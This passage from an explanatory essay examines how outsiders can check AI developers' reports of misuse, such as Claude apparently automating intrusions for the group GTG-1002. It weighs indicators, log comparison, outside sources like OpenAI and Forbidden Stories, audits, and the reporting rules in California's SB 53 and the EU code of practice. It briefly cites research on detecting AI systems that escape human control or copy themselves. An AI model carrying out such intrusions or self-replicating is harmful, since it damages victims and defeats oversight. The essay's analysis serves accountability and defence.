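Even a perfect indicator reveals almost nothing about the model's role, because a victim's server receives the same command whether a person typed it or Claude wrote it. But outsiders can sometimes infer that attackers used AI. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity, which also published indicators, concluded with high confidence that a group it calls UTA0388 used language models. According to The Stack, Volexity based this on the group's nonsensical decisions, its speed and the variety of its campaigns, and admitted that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. This method can show that a model was probably involved, but it can't easily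 show which one.

The best test of Claude's role in an attack would be to compare Anthropic's logs with the victim's. If Anthropic's log shows that Claude sent an unusual command at 14:03:22 and the victim's server received the same command a moment later, Claude almost certainly took part. A victim could make this comparison for one intrusion without seeing the rest of Anthropic's logs, and could publicly confirm the result without revealing what the attackers stole. But there may be no victim of GTG-1002 willing to do this, since companies rarely like to publicize a break-in.

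Anthropic was more open in September 2026. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that security experts largely applauded the new report and that it included indicators security teams could use. For example, Anthropic listed network addresses and domains for the French-speaking hacker who attacked political parties. For the French advertising agency's fake news network, it listed a sample of the websites, their matching X accounts and an identifier that tied the sites to one operator. A researcher can examine those websites and judge whether they are connected.

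The coverage was uneven. Anthropic listed no indicators for the hacking group in Hunan, the case most similar to GTG-1002, although the group had targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic may have had good reason to omit some details, since naming the major security product in which the group had found unknown flaws could have helped other attackers. But that doesn't explain why it withheld the addresses of the group's servers. In several surveillance cases, Anthropic's "indicators" were descriptions of the user or lists of typical phrases, which help readers understand a case but give them little to search for.

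Anthropic's new report also doesn't fill the gaps in the old one. It mentions "GTG-10002, as previously reported", presumably the same group as GTG-1002, but adds no indicators or evidence of identity. As Martin notes, it also gives no overall figures for the scale of misuse. Indicators can help outsiders check the cases a developer chose to publish, but not whether those cases are typical.

### Three outside sources

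In three of the cases in its September report, Anthropic relied partly on work by others. That work is a useful check on Anthropic's claims if the outside source had its own evidence and could have found that Anthropic was wrong.

| Case | Outside source | Source's own evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts | OpenAI | Activity on OpenAI's service | The user was worth investigating |
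| Central African radio | All Eyes on Wagner | Its investigation of the Wagner Group | The station's history and the identities of people involved |
| Surveillance platform for Iran and the Gulf | Forbidden Stories | A company brochure in leaked Colombian military files | S2T had marketed a similar product |

OpenAI's tip about Kenya came from records that Anthropic could not see, so it is independent evidence in that respect. Anthropic says the tip concerned "recidivist activity", so OpenAI had apparently dealt with the same people before. Two developers are less likely than one to misunderstand an operation if they notice it separately, but Anthropic looked because of OpenAI's tip, and it does not report what the tip contained. OpenAI may have identified a campaign for the energy minister, or only a suspicious group of accounts. If it identified only the accounts, Anthropic is the sole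 source for its conclusions about Kenyan politics.

An outsider can check the public part of the case. Anthropic published two of the hashtags, #PowerReliefKE and #PoweringTheNewKenya, so a researcher could look for groups of near-identical posts that praise the minister. Finding them would support the claim that someone coordinated a campaign, but it wouldn't show that Claude wrote the posts, because people who hire influencers often give them all the same text.

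All Eyes on Wagner provides a stronger check on the Central African case. It knew about the network before Anthropic did, and its investigators studied people and institutions rather than chat logs. It had reported that the Wagner Group created and funded the radio station in 2017. Readers can examine that work without relying on Anthropic.

The agreement about who was involved is harder to assess. Anthropic says the project's reporting helped start its review and "independently confirmed" the identities. If the logs contained a name and the project had found the same name through its own sources, the two findings support each other. If Anthropic learned the name from the project and then looked for an account that fitted, the match is much weaker evidence. Anthropic could settle this by stating what investigators had learned about the user's identity from the logs before comparing them with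 the project's reporting.

Forbidden Stories is the most independent of the three in that Anthropic's findings can't have influenced it. It published its investigation of S2T in February 2023, more than three years before Anthropic banned the account. For the same reason, the journalists could not have known about this account. Their brochure shows what S2T wanted to sell, but it can't show who was using Claude in 2026.

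Anthropic puts it the other way round, saying that its findings corroborate the journalists' investigation. For that to be true, Anthropic must have had other grounds for connecting the account to S2T, because it can't use the resemblance to the brochure as confirmation if that was the main reason for the attribution. The two also overlap only partly. The brochure described infiltrating private chat groups and breaking into people's devices, whereas Anthropic found a pilot project that analysed social media posts and prepared fake accounts. It found no evidence that the later stages had reached real targets.

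None of the three outside sources could confirm what Claude wrote. That matters less because Anthropic's own logs support claims about Claude's output better than any other claims. The logs are weakest on who the people were and what they did elsewhere, so the outside sources are most valuable there.

### Giving more people access

Developers already exchange some evidence, and this is probably the quickest way to check a case. If Anthropic sends OpenAI a list of network addresses, OpenAI can search its own records within hours, without either company sharing its customers' conversations. Graham asked Congress for better channels between developers and the government. US law protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyber threats, but members of Congress warned at the hearing that this protection was due to expire in January 2026.

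Private sharing leaves most people out. A hospital without an agreement with Anthropic would not have received the GTG-1002 indicators, and a journalist could not have asked to see them. Developers could make their exchanges more useful to the public by publishing the results. Readers would learn much more from a statement that three other companies had searched for a group and two had found it than from one that Anthropic had shared its findings "where appropriate". Publishing would help most if companies also reported searches that found nothing.

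Independent researchers could check things that a rival company has little reason to examine. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists to study how outsiders might detect AI systems that escape human control. They concluded that public information can reveal warning signs, but that many of the most useful records, such as telemetry and internal logs, belong to companies. Outsiders who want to detect misuse by users face the same obstacle. The paper rates the chance of spotting an AI system that makes unexpected connections or copies itself as low for outsiders, but high if regulators can get access to private data. It recommends formal data-sharing arrangements and funding from outside the AI industry.

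Researchers could test a figure like "80 to 90%" for Claude's share of the work by reading only a sample of the logs. Anthropic could define what counts as a task, draw 400 tasks at random from the GTG-1002 logs and remove the victims' details. Two researchers could then independently judge whether Claude or a person had done each one. If they attributed 85% to Claude, the margin of error from sampling would be about 3.5 percentage points either way. If they often disagreed about who had done a task, the original percentage was never very precise.

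The same approach would be harder to apply to the Kenyan posts or the biology cases, where it is hard to tell what the user intended. Researchers could read the same conversation as Anthropic's staff and be just as uncertain. They might also recognise a scientist from an unpublished research plan, even without a name, so a developer would have to limit who could read such files and what information they could take away.

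An outside auditor, bound to confidentiality, could read a case file that is too sensitive to show most researchers and report whether it supports each published claim. This would be a good way to resolve the attribution of GTG-1002, since Anthropic could show the auditor the evidence that Klein withheld. An audit might also have caught the September report's conflicting statements about the UN testimony.

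A more serious problem is that a developer could describe every published case accurately but leave out embarrassing ones, and an auditor who saw only the published cases would miss this. The auditor should therefore also itself draw a random sample from all investigations and bans, and check whether the published cases fairly represent them. It would help if someone other than the developer chose the auditor, because a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

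David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, sees a danger in treating developers too harshly. Martin reports that he pointed out that the public knew about the September cases only because Anthropic had investigated them, and warned that companies will stop sharing such findings if nobody rewards or requires it. Voluntary audits could make this worse, since a company that publishes nothing gives an auditor nothing to criticise. A legal duty to report would also apply to companies that would otherwise publish nothing.

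### Does the law require developers to report misuse?

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers misuse by users only in extreme cases. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers would clearly have to report an incident in which a user made a biological weapon with expert-level help from a model and killed 60 people.

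The law almost certainly would not require a developer to report a case like GTG-1002. Anthropic reported no deaths and no damage on the scale the law requires. The law's category for cyberattacks also covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and GTG-1002's operators approved the main steps. The dispute about autonomy could therefore have legal consequences. Emphasising how independently a model acted makes a case sound more important, but if the damage were large enough, it would also bring the case closer to one the developer has to report.

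Even a report under SB 53 would not let outsiders check much. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

Developers of the most capable models can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires signatories to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A serious incident is one in which a model directly or indirectly leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Indirect harm can include harm that a user causes with the model's help. The code also requires signatories to assess the risks of cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

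Most of the cases in a threat report would still fall below the code's threshold or be hard to classify. The Kenyan posts apparently reached nobody. GTG-1002's break-ins might qualify if the stolen data led to serious harm, but the developer would first have to find out whether it did, which developers often can't. The reports go to the AI Office, not the public. A regulator, unlike a journalist, could question a developer about them, but readers would have to trust the regulator as well as the company.
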